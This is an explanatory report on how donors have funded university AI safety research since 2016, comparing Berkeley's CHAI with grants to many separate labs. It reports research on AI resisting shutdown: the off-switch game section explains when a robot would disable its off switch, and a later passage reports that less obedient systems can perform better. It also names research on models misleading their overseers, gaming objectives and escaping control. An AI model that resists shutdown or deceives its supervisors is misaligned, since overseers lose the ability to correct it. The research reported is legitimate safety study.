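# Philanthropic funding of university AI safety labs since 2022, compared with the flagship-center model

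## How donors began to pay for AI safety research at universities

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means making the systems do what their designers intend. AI companies, independent nonprofits, and university professors all do this work, and since 2015 private donors have paid a growing number of professors to take it up. Two awards from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy show how widely donors' approaches have varied.

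In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It gave its reasons in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) posted the news on August 29. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $16,604,737 for many separate projects on deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI. Good Ventures, in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), lists 24 recipients at 21 institutions, nearly all of them professors. If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan is on the list and was also among the professors attached to CHAI at its launch.

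### The donors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Its staff found and recommended grants and the foundation paid for them, so the same award often appears on both organizations' websites. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, a change meant to accompany more work for other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes.

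Technical AI safety was a modest part of donors' giving for years. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put the organization's 2025 giving in this area at $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. The totals cover nonprofits as well as universities, so they reveal little about funding for professors, but they show that most of the money is recent.

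Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is the other main donor. According to the Technion's notice *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), the philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals, Science of Trustworthy AI, offers one- to three-year awards of either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million and more. Schmidt Sciences has also put money into a call on the safety of AI systems that interact with one another, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

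### What a grant buys in a university lab

A computer science lab is a small group led by one professor, the principal investigator (PI), who sets the research agenda, applies for grants and is responsible for them. Doctoral students do much of the daily work and typically stay about five years. Postdocs, who already have doctorates, work on shorter contracts. In the United States, the university usually pays the professor's salary during the academic year, while the PI has to raise money for students' stipends and tuition, postdocs' salaries, computing and often the PI's own summer pay. A student with a fellowship or a teaching post costs the PI less. The formal recipient of a federal grant is the institution, not the professor, as the Good Science Project explains in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs*. Private donors have also mostly made their awards to universities.

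A few awards give a rough idea of what it costs to support a graduate student. Open Philanthropy estimated that fellowships for eight doctoral students in 2019 would cost $2,325,000 over five years, or about $58,000 per student per year if all eight drew money for the whole period. Grants that run through a lab cost more per student because they also cover other expenses. In 2017 Stanford's Percy Liang received about $334,000 a year for about three students and a share of his own research time, or roughly $111,000 per student. At that rate, $690,000 over two years supports a team of three. The smallest awards pay for little beyond individual students. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the University of California, Santa Cruz $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students in Cihang Xie's lab.

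The university also takes a share for buildings and administration, known as indirect costs or overhead. For federal grants, each American institution negotiates a rate with the government and adds it to the direct costs of the research. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, gives the example of a project with $100,000 of direct costs and a 50% rate, which brings in $150,000, a third of it for overhead. NBER's *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding* describes a study of 354 research institutions by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, which found that negotiated rates often exceed 50 to 60% but that caps and exclusions leave universities with much less. Azoulay and Gross discuss this result in Statecraft's *How to Save Science Funding*.

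Private foundations pay far lower indirect-cost rates than the government does. Carnegie Mellon's staff list, *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information*, shows rates ranging from zero at the Grable Foundation to 10% at the Gates Foundation and 20% at the Ford Foundation. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs. Schmidt Sciences allows no indirect costs unless the award agreement expressly permits them, though its 2026 call accepts up to 10%. About $909,000 of a $1 million award goes directly to research at a 10% rate, compared with about $667,000 at 50%. Part of that gain is a subsidy from the university, which still has to pay for overhead such as heating. Any claim that philanthropic grants produce more per dollar than government grants has to account for this subsidy.

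A lab's freedom to spend depends partly on the form of its funding. A project grant pays for specified work over a fixed period, while general support funds the work of a group or institution as a whole. A gift usually carries fewer reporting duties than a grant, and an unrestricted gift lets the recipient decide how to use it. In practice, these labels don't reliably show how much freedom a lab has. Schmidt Sciences regards gifts as less of an administrative burden on the university and the principal investigator, but under its *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), it funds large multi-year projects through one-year gifts or grants, and each further year depends on progress. A professor who wants to promise a student five years of support may be better off with a three-year grant than with a gift that must be renewed annually.

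### The two models and a fair comparison

A flagship center is a single named university center that receives a large multi-year grant and brings together several professors, staff and students to work on a shared program. CHAI is the standard example. In the distributed-lab model, the funder gives separate grants to many professors' labs, each with its own agenda, as in April 2022. The two models can overlap on one campus, since a professor may belong to a center and also run a separately funded lab.

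*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) lists three goals for Open Philanthropy's grants to leading AI researchers: a pipeline of younger researchers, progress on technical problems, and a firmer standing for AI safety as a field. Open Philanthropy gave similar reasons for funding the Berkeley center. Grants to individual researchers and flagship centers can therefore reasonably be judged by the same tests, although each test can mislead in its own way.

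Results per dollar is the obvious measure but perhaps the hardest to apply. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work that the 2017 grant supported, so crediting the grant with everything his lab published would overstate its results. Counting only papers that name the funder could miss work that the students' salaries made possible. A center's grant also pays for things that don't result in papers, such as visitors and a place where newcomers can ask questions.

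The number of people trained is easier to count, but a doctorate lasts longer than most project grants. A two-year award may pay for the middle of a degree that another donor began funding and a company's internship will finish. Durability means whether the students, the courses and the professor's interest remain after the last payment. Range of ideas means how many independent research agendas the money supported. Funding many labs has an advantage here in principle, but loses it if the funder has already told all of them what to work on in its call for proposals.

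A grant's counterfactual effect is what it changed compared with what would have happened without it. The funder could argue for this effect fairly directly in the center's case, because it understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new money. But an established professor has other grants and may have done the same work anyway. The most useful evidence of an effect would be a change in what the professor studied after the award, which grant notices do not record.

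The center and the labs were funded at different times, which complicates all of these tests. Berger recalled in Coefficient Giving's letter that talent was scarce and the early field was so small that his organization mainly funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centers. In 2016 there may not have been twenty-odd professors with suitable projects. If the 2022 labs did better per dollar, that could be partly because the center had spent the intervening years making the subject respectable.

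### Single professors before 2022

Donors were funding individual projects before CHAI opened, although the two awards suggest that they tried a center first and turned to individual labs later. In 2015, a year before CHAI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, used money from Elon Musk to run a public competition for both "project grants" and "center grants". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that nearly 300 teams applied and that the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. The average grant was roughly $190,000. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund more proposals. Russell led one of the winning projects, and by the time CHAI opened he held about $340,000 from the institute.

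That first competition also exposed a weakness of small grants. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the organizers followed reviewers' advice and told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and GiveWell thought that small budgets may have kept out some strong proposals from leading institutions and left deep learning under-represented. It also thought that some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere, but it made the grant anyway, partly because it did not want to discourage talented applicants in a new field.

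From 2017, Open Philanthropy gave individual professors much larger sums. It first gave Liang $25,000 in March 2017, solely so he could spend time on the application process. The full grant of $1,337,600 over four years followed in May. Two technical advisers reviewed his proposal, and staff planned to check in about every six months. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, but chose to leave his research directions open and keep discussing them with him. In October, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) announced two gifts totaling $1,450,016 for a four-year project by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Each would spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students. They could also change their focus during the project. Dragan was already a co-investigator at CHAI.

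In December 2019, Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, received a three-year grant of $1,111,000 to fund students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Liang another grant, of $1,500,000 over three years.

Around the same time, a group of awards funded research on adversarial robustness, the problem of keeping a model accurate when someone alters its inputs to fool it. Open Philanthropy recommended the largest, $1,430,000 over three years, for Aleksander Madry's work at MIT. It also recommended $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, and it lists $590,000 for Wieland Brendel and $300,000 for Matthias Hein, both at Tübingen, and $330,000 for David Wagner at Berkeley. Good Ventures reports $330,000 for Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon. Its *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*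 (2021) dates Robin Jia's $320,000 award at that university to August 2021. The seven awards total about $4 million and already followed the distributed-lab model, applied to one topic.

The awards to professors, from Liang's planning grant through Jia's, total about $9.5 million. CHAI had received nearly twice as much by then. In addition to its launch grant, it received $200,000 for students and postdocs (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*) and a five-year renewal of $11,955,246 in January 2021 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*).

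The scale and method of funding changed in 2022. One round paid out more than all those professors had received in five years. Open Philanthropy had worked out Liang's grant with him over months, but now it published a call with a deadline, open to anyone, for projects of up to $1 million and two years in research directions that Beckstead and Bergal had described in advance. Bergal posted the call in October 2021 as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (request for proposals), under her username, abergal (2021).

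| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Launch grant to CHAI, $5.6 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| May 2017 | First large grant to Percy Liang, Stanford | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2017 | Gifts for Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2019 | Grant for Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | Good Ventures |
| January 2021 | CHAI renewal, $12.0 million | Good Ventures |
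| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy's public call on alignment | abergal |
| April 2022 | Awards from that call, $16.6 million | Good Ventures |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy's larger call on technical AI safety | Coefficient Giving |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
| May 2026 | Deadline of Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI call | Technion |
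| August 2026 | Deadline of the multi-agent safety call | Cooperative AI Foundation |

Donors continued to make large awards to single institutions in 2022 and afterward. Open Philanthropy lists $13,277,348 to MIT in 2022 for research on AI trends and impacts, followed by $2.9 million in 2023 and $3.6 million in 2025. This research is not closely related to alignment, but the funding is on the scale of a flagship center's. Individual labs have also become expensive to fund. In May 2025, Steinhardt's lab received $2,587,634 for three years of computing alone, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). That is about $860,000 a year, compared with the $1.1 million a year that Open Philanthropy initially gave CHAI.

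## What the record of Berkeley's center shows

CHAI has been running for ten years, long enough to compare its record with its main donor's expectations. Most of the evidence comes from the donor's grant notices and the center's own reports, and both the donor and the center have a stake in the answer. Their figures are useful, though a few need correcting.

### What Open Philanthropy expected

Like the later grants to individual professors, the 2016 grant was meant to help build a field. Open Philanthropy hoped that a center would give newcomers a place to learn about and discuss AI safety, let committed researchers spend more time on it, and establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy was studying how new fields get started, and had the impression that successful philanthropic efforts very often included new academic centers. This is fairly weak evidence for funding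 centers, because it doesn't account for the centers that failed.

Open Philanthropy also made the grant because of its confidence in Stuart Russell. It knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks that worried it, and it considered him a good communicator with a strong reputation in the field. Although the center is the standard example of the flagship model, it was spread over three universities from the start. Seven other professors joined Russell: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

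Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant covered $1.1 million a year. Besides his award from the Future of Life Institute, Russell had about $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this money was already committed, or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant without waiting for the result.

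Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The condition about reputation was probably met. Founders Pledge's donor recommendation, *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, cites Daniel Dewey, a grant investigator for Open Philanthropy, who judged in 2017 that there was some evidence CHAI was helping the field grow. The spending condition is more doubtful. The launch grant and the Leverhulme money came to about $1.26 million a year, and Russell's other two awards, spread over two years, bring the total to roughly $1.6 million. Students' fellowships or other donors could have made up the difference, so the forecast may still have come true. Settling this would require a figure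 for the center's 2018 spending, but Russell's later progress reports, from 2022 and 2023, give no spending totals.

### The money that followed

Open Philanthropy's renewal in January 2021 more than doubled its annual support, to about $2.4 million. Good Ventures gives the purpose as expanding research and student training. The renewal seems to have grown since. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million by June 2022, while its three direct grants to the center now total $17.7 million. The extra $600,000 or so probably comes from a change to the renewal that Good Ventures notes in April 2024.

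The center also received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires people and buys equipment for CHAI. Open Philanthropy first paid for engineers, because professors and students had persuaded it that engineers could help CHAI make more progress. It then gave a two-year grant for machine learning researchers and other support, and a larger one for a computing cluster and someone to help run it. A separate grant for interns began at $500,000 and had grown to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which reproduces the funder's entry.

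| Date of award | Paid to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Research engineers |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers and other support |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
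| Probably February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 | Interns |

These awards total about $20.8 million, not counting an earlier grant to BERI in July 2017. A comparison with separate labs that counts only awards to the university would miss the BERI grants, which make up about $3 million of what Open Philanthropy spent on the center. Even with those grants, Open Philanthropy's support was well below the $7 million a year that Russell once thought the center could use.

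### What a center can do that a single lab cannot

The annual workshop is perhaps the clearest example. The first took place in May 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Founders Pledge reports 85 people at the 2019 meeting, at an estimated cost of $1,000 each, and 150 at the 2020 online meeting. CHAI planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to the tenth, a four-day retreat on the California coast in June 2026, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). One professor could organize a meeting of that size, but it would take up much of the time that a grant is supposed to free for research. CHAI had staff for the job, although its first assistant director didn't arrive until October 2017, more than a year after the launch, and its first research scientist until March 2018.

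A center can also take in people who don't fit any professor's group. CHAI usually had about seven interns a year, some of whom already had technical jobs and wanted to move into safety research. Jonathan Stray, a former journalist and software developer, came as a visiting scholar in 2021 and stayed as a full-time senior scientist working on recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media.

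Rohin Shah's career comes close to what Open Philanthropy had in mind. He began his doctorate at Berkeley on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI let him change fields without leaving the university, though as far as his biography shows, it wasn't what convinced him. He then wrote a weekly summary of alignment research that grew out of emails circulated inside CHAI. Another student, Daniel Filan, started a podcast in which he interviews researchers about their safety papers. Projects like these help newcomers well beyond Berkeley.

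The center's reputation is harder to value. Founders Pledge thought CHAI's academic standing was especially useful because the risks it studied were controversial. Russell chose to send most of the center's papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, and he believes this helped make safety a respectable subject. There is some outside support for his view. In October 2022 the National Science Foundation paid for a CHAI workshop on provably safe AI, the first the center had held with government money. It brought together 51 people from fields including control theory, law and health care.

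Some of the practical advantages don't require a center. BERI can hire engineers or buy computing for one lab, just as it can for several. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 directly to Dragan's Berkeley lab and supported the same work through BERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. A donor can't easily give a single lab the large annual meeting, or the name that makes students from other departments think of approaching it.

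### An early result: the off-switch game

CHAI's research grew out of an objection to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a system a fixed objective. If they leave out something important, the system pursues the wrong thing. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, set out an alternative in which the machine's purpose is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine doesn't know exactly what they prefer, and it treats their behavior as evidence. In the mathematical version, called an assistance game, a person and a machine work toward the same payoff, but the machine has to learn from the person what that payoff is.

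The off-switch game applies this idea to the question of when a machine that could disable its own off switch would choose to leave it alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, posted a first version with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell in November 2016.

Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it proposes the plan and leaves its off switch working, an owner who knows what she wants will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 6 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The robot therefore has a reason to leave her in control even if nobody has ordered it to.

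The same reasoning works for any plan. If U is the plan's unknown value to the owner and she blocks every harmful plan, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the expected value of acting at once or shutting down, whichever is better.

The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is unsure what the plan is worth. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 points expects the same score whether it waits or not, so even a slight delay, or a small chance that the owner will make a mistake, gives it a reason to disable the switch. Russell acknowledged that a machine whose designers give it the wrong starting assumptions can become convinced that it knows what people want, and then resist being shut down. He described the result as a partial solution that had "taken a bite out of" the problem. Founders Pledge made a stronger claim to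 donors, that CHAI had proved its approach leads to systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans".

In a less reassuring companion paper in 2017, Smitha Milli, another Berkeley student, and her co-authors found that a machine performs best when it is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Russell concluded that commercial pressure for better performance will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

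The group behind CHAI already had its best-known idea, assistance games, before the grant arrived. Founders Pledge dates the first paper on the idea to June 2016, two months before the center opened, and the off-switch paper followed less than three months after the launch. The grant did not pay for the discovery, but it helped the group extend the idea over several years, which is valuable.

### Papers and alumni

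CHAI researchers published 54 papers between July 2020 and December 2021, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) reports 32 papers by student researchers in the twelve months from May 2022. Both counts amount to more than 30 papers a year, although they may not cover the same people.

Neither number measures what Open Philanthropy's money bought. The 2022 list includes papers by affiliates at other universities and several papers on robot learning that have little to do with safety. It also includes at least four papers that Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley student, wrote with Jacob Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy had been funding Steinhardt's students separately since 2019. One of the papers with Steinhardt introduced a test of language models' general knowledge that AI companies later used widely. Crediting that paper to both the center and Steinhardt's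 lab would count it twice.

The figures for people need similar care. In 2022 Russell reported that six CHAI students had finished doctorates and gone on to DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State and the self-driving car company Cruise. But the new Oregon State professor, Karthika Mohan, had earned her doctorate at UCLA and been a postdoc at CHAI. The report also repeats the 2020 description of the center's size word for word (9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliates and about 30 graduate students and postdocs), though it lists eight new affiliates and eight new graduate students.

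CHAI's *Our People* gives a better picture of where people went. In September 2026, it listed 15 former doctoral students. Three had become professors, at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Five worked at nonprofits concerned with AI safety, including Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, who ran FAR AI. Six were at companies, including two each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The last headed an organization called Hortus AI. Hadfield-Menell, the MIT professor, now leads a lab of the kind that donors fund separately, so the other model's results will include some of what the center produced.

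This list is impressive and is probably the best evidence in the center's favor. But CHAI chose whom to include, and most of these people would have earned Berkeley doctorates without the center. Five of the 15, including all three professors, started before 2016. Another three started in 2016 and must have applied before the center opened. The center may have influenced what these eight studied and whom they met, but it can't have brought them to Berkeley.

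### One leader and one main donor

CHAI still depends heavily on Russell. Five of the seven research fellows on its website name him as their mentor or supervisor. He gave 29 invited talks in the 18 months to the end of 2021, including the BBC's Reith Lectures, and he took part in most of the government meetings that CHAI reported in 2023. Much of the center's influence on how people think about AI also came through his own books, which he might well have written without a center. *Human Compatible* (2019) was aimed at general readers, and the latest edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, covers the center's technical work.

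This dependence limits what a donor considering another center can learn from CHAI. Its record shows that a university center devoted to AI safety can attract students, publish at the leading conferences and last a decade, none of which was certain in 2016, but it doesn't show how often such centers succeed. Open Philanthropy picked Russell because it knew of nobody comparable, so it would have rated the leader of a second center lower. Interest in AI also grew enormously over the same years, which made it easier for anyone in the field to recruit. And there is no similar department without a center to compare with Berkeley's.

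The center depends heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy. Besides Open Philanthropy's $17.1 million, EA Forum lists about $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave 95% of the three funders' total. Other gifts would lower that share a little, but they would not be enough to protect the center if Open Philanthropy lost interest.

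Outside opinion isn't much of a check on that supporter either. Founders Pledge recommended CHAI as one of the best options for donors worried about AI, but its endorsement largely repeats Open Philanthropy's. Founders Pledge openly relied on current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and it cited the 2016 grant notice for its view of Russell's focus on extreme risks.

### Language models and the center's agenda

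A shared program gives a center coherence, but if the technology changes, the whole group can end up working on the wrong kind of system. CHAI planned its research around machines that people would design to be uncertain about human wishes. Developers of large language models instead train a neural network on huge amounts of text and then adjust its behavior, and nobody fully understands how the result works. By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, these models were the kind of AI that most urgently needed to be made safe.

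Russell argued in 2023 that language models had made CHAI's approach more important. He thought it wasn't enough for a system to seem to work, and that its designers should be able to prove it will behave well in situations they didn't expect. He pointed to a project in which CHAI researchers and their collaborators used a strategy that no human player would have fallen for to beat Go programs that play far better than any human. This is good evidence that very capable systems can fail in ways their makers don't foresee. It doesn't show that CHAI's alternative could be built at anything like the same scale, and in 2020 Russell had described work on it as only in its first phase.

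The publication list suggests that Russell, the center's leader, changed direction less than the field did. It has 13 entries under his name for the year to May 2023 (the Go paper appears twice), and none mentions language models in its title. Most deal with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or with how several agents cooperate. Others at CHAI were quicker to work on language models. Hendrycks and his co-authors had been testing them before ChatGPT came out, and a student, Lawrence Chan, was comparing them with humans at predicting text.

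The center has made room for language models in its workshops without giving up its original program. In 2023 the alignment of language models was one of eight subject areas. The 2026 call for posters listed "LLM safety and guardrails" alongside assistance games, probabilistic programming and the formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that they meet a specification. CHAI's *Our Research* still describes the center's aim as "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". Whether that is a weakness depends on whether anyone can make the approach practical. If someone does, a donor will be glad that one group stuck with it while most others moved to language models. For now, the center offers less variety of ideas than its number of professors would suggest.

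### The center in 2025 and 2026

Several of the founding professors have moved elsewhere or divided their time. Abbeel was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, as the center was getting started, and went to Amazon in 2024. Dragan went to Google DeepMind the same year to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. Griffiths moved to Princeton. CHAI still lists all three as faculty, but it isn't clear how much time any of them gives to the center, and the page is out of date. It still says that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo will join Princeton in July 2018. A professor who runs safety work at a leading company may do more good there, so these departures don't necessarily waste a donor's money. But they do leave students with less supervision and make the center rely more on Russell.

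CHAI has replaced some of the lost capacity. Two newer faculty members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, use AI to study health, inequality and public policy, which moves the center somewhat away from its original concern with controlling very powerful machines. The research fellows' work is closer to that concern. Ben Plaut studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, and Michael Cohen studies the conditions under which advanced planning systems might escape human control. Khanh Nguyen looks for ways AI agents can communicate better with the people they work for. Mark Nitzberg is executive director, and the center also has an assistant director and a BERI-employed assistant to Russell. In 2020 it had a staff of five.

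It has become harder to tell how much these people produce. In September 2026, the menu on CHAI's *News* page listed only one annual report, which runs to May 2023. There is therefore no comparable public account of the papers, graduates and hires from the last three years of the renewal, for which Open Philanthropy paid about $7 million.

The renewal's five years, counted from the date of the award, ended in January 2026, two months after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It is unclear what has replaced the money. CHAI still planned its largest workshop yet for June 2026, so it evidently had funds, which may have come from a new grant, other donors or what remained of the old grant.

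## What Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals asked for

In its public calls for proposals, Open Philanthropy described the research it wanted before it knew who would offer to do it, whereas it had chosen Russell before working out what his center needed. The calls are therefore good evidence of what the funder hoped to get from professors and how much freedom it meant to leave them. Five are relevant here: one from October 2021, two from November 2023 and two from early 2025.

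### Four research directions in 2021

Open Philanthropy's staff treated the 2021 call as an experiment and did not know whether they would run more. Before publishing it, they posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and invited comments. Readers could suggest changes to the wording and structure, but staff said they were unlikely to add or remove research directions. One reader asked about work that would apply equally well to systems not based on deep learning. Staff replied that they would accept applications for such projects but judge them by how well they dealt with the problems of deep learning.

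The final call named four directions. The first was measuring and forecasting risks, for which Open Philanthropy wanted experiments on specific failures, such as a model earning a high score without doing what its designers meant, and on how those failures change as models improve. The second was techniques for enhancing human feedback, because a common training method relies on people to rate a model's answers, and some work is too complicated or too slow for a person to judge. The third was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, for example by matching small parts of it to algorithms that people can follow. The fourth was truthful and honest AI, meaning models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, without doing worse on standard tests.

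Beckstead and Bergal explained the worry behind all four, noting that colleagues might not share every part of it. They thought AI systems might plausibly do the vast majority of productive work later this century. They feared that systems more capable than people could pursue aims nobody had intended, and hold on to power to achieve them.

Open Philanthropy asked every applicant for a project description of two to five pages that covered the planned steps, what a successful project would teach, and how that result would lower the chance of humans losing control to power-seeking AI. It advised applicants to spend most of the space on the first two points but said it would examine the third critically. Applicants didn't have to share Beckstead and Bergal's fears, but they did have to write a convincing argument that started from them, which was more agreement than Open Philanthropy had asked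 of Liang in 2017.

Open Philanthropy limited grants to $1 million and two years, which was tight for a university lab. Applicants who wanted more had to explain why they could not scale the work down to fit those limits. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, but it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. It also offered to pay for access to OpenAI's commercial language models.

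Proposals were due on January 10, 2022. Staff planned to tell applicants by late February whether they had passed the first stage, ask some of them further questions or interview them, and decide by late March. Successful applicants had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. These requirements were light, and a professor taking on a new doctoral student would have found it harder to fund the three years of the degree that the grant didn't cover.

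### Paying for tests of AI agents

Open Philanthropy issued its next calls in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. In the larger one, it asked for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, for language-model agents. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by using a web browser or running programs. Each project had to deliver a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent that had attempted them.

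Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing costs. It wanted the hardest tasks to resemble real professional work and to take a human expert at least a few hours. It would accept tests that were expensive to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks. It ruled out several kinds of work that many professors would have called AI safety, including testing whether agents refuse harmful requests and measuring a model's values or fairness. These exclusions kept the call focused, but a lab with a good idea in one of those areas could not seek funding for it under this call that year.

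Ajeya Cotra, who led the call at Open Philanthropy, took comments on a draft from Liang and several other academics, so the specification wasn't purely the funder's. The field was small enough to create awkward connections. The call's examples of eligible work included tasks from METR, an evaluation group that began within an organization founded by Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Cotra was married to Christiano.

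The call closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants. The companion call, for broader research on the real-world effects of language models, closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued another call on the subject, this one for work on capability evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* describes three areas: harder tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, better science behind such tests, and ways for outside evaluators to examine a company's models without weakening its security. According to Open Philanthropy's announcement, grants would range from $200,000 to $5 million, and applications were open until April 1, 2025.

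In 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff accepted benchmarks whose hardest tasks would take an expert a few hours. Little more than a year later, they wanted tasks that would challenge the world's best experts and take them days or longer, because models were already doing well on some of the earlier tests. British and American government institutes had nonetheless used two benchmarks from the 2023 call, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

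The evaluations call also began with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that staff used to decide who could submit a full proposal. Open Philanthropy suggested spending no more than an hour on the EOI and expected a full proposal to take another two to six hours. It said in one place that a first answer would take two weeks and in another that it would take three, and warned that most applicants would get no feedback.

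### Twenty-one areas in 2025

The broadest call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), opened at about the same time. It announced roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The 2021 call had led to $16.6 million in awards. Staff encouraged applications from researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics, since many people had recently moved into safety research and done well.

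Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about how little time there might be. Beckstead and Bergal had written about the course of the century, but in the 2025 call Open Philanthropy asked researchers to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most of the tasks of today's knowledge workers within a few years. It wanted safety methods for systems of roughly human ability, and methods that would keep working for far more capable ones. It doubted that any existing method would keep working for those more capable systems.

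It listed 21 research areas in five groups:

- **Adversarial machine learning** (five areas) uses one team to build a safeguard and another to look for ways around it.
- **Sophisticated misbehavior** (five areas) covers experiments on whether models can mislead the people who train, test and supervise them.
- **Model transparency** (seven areas) covers methods for reading a model's internal activity and using it to predict or change what the model does.
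- **Trust from first principles** (two areas) seeks theories that would let engineers predict a model's behavior without understanding all of its parts.
- **Alternative approaches** (two areas) covers conceptual research on AI risk and entirely new research agendas.

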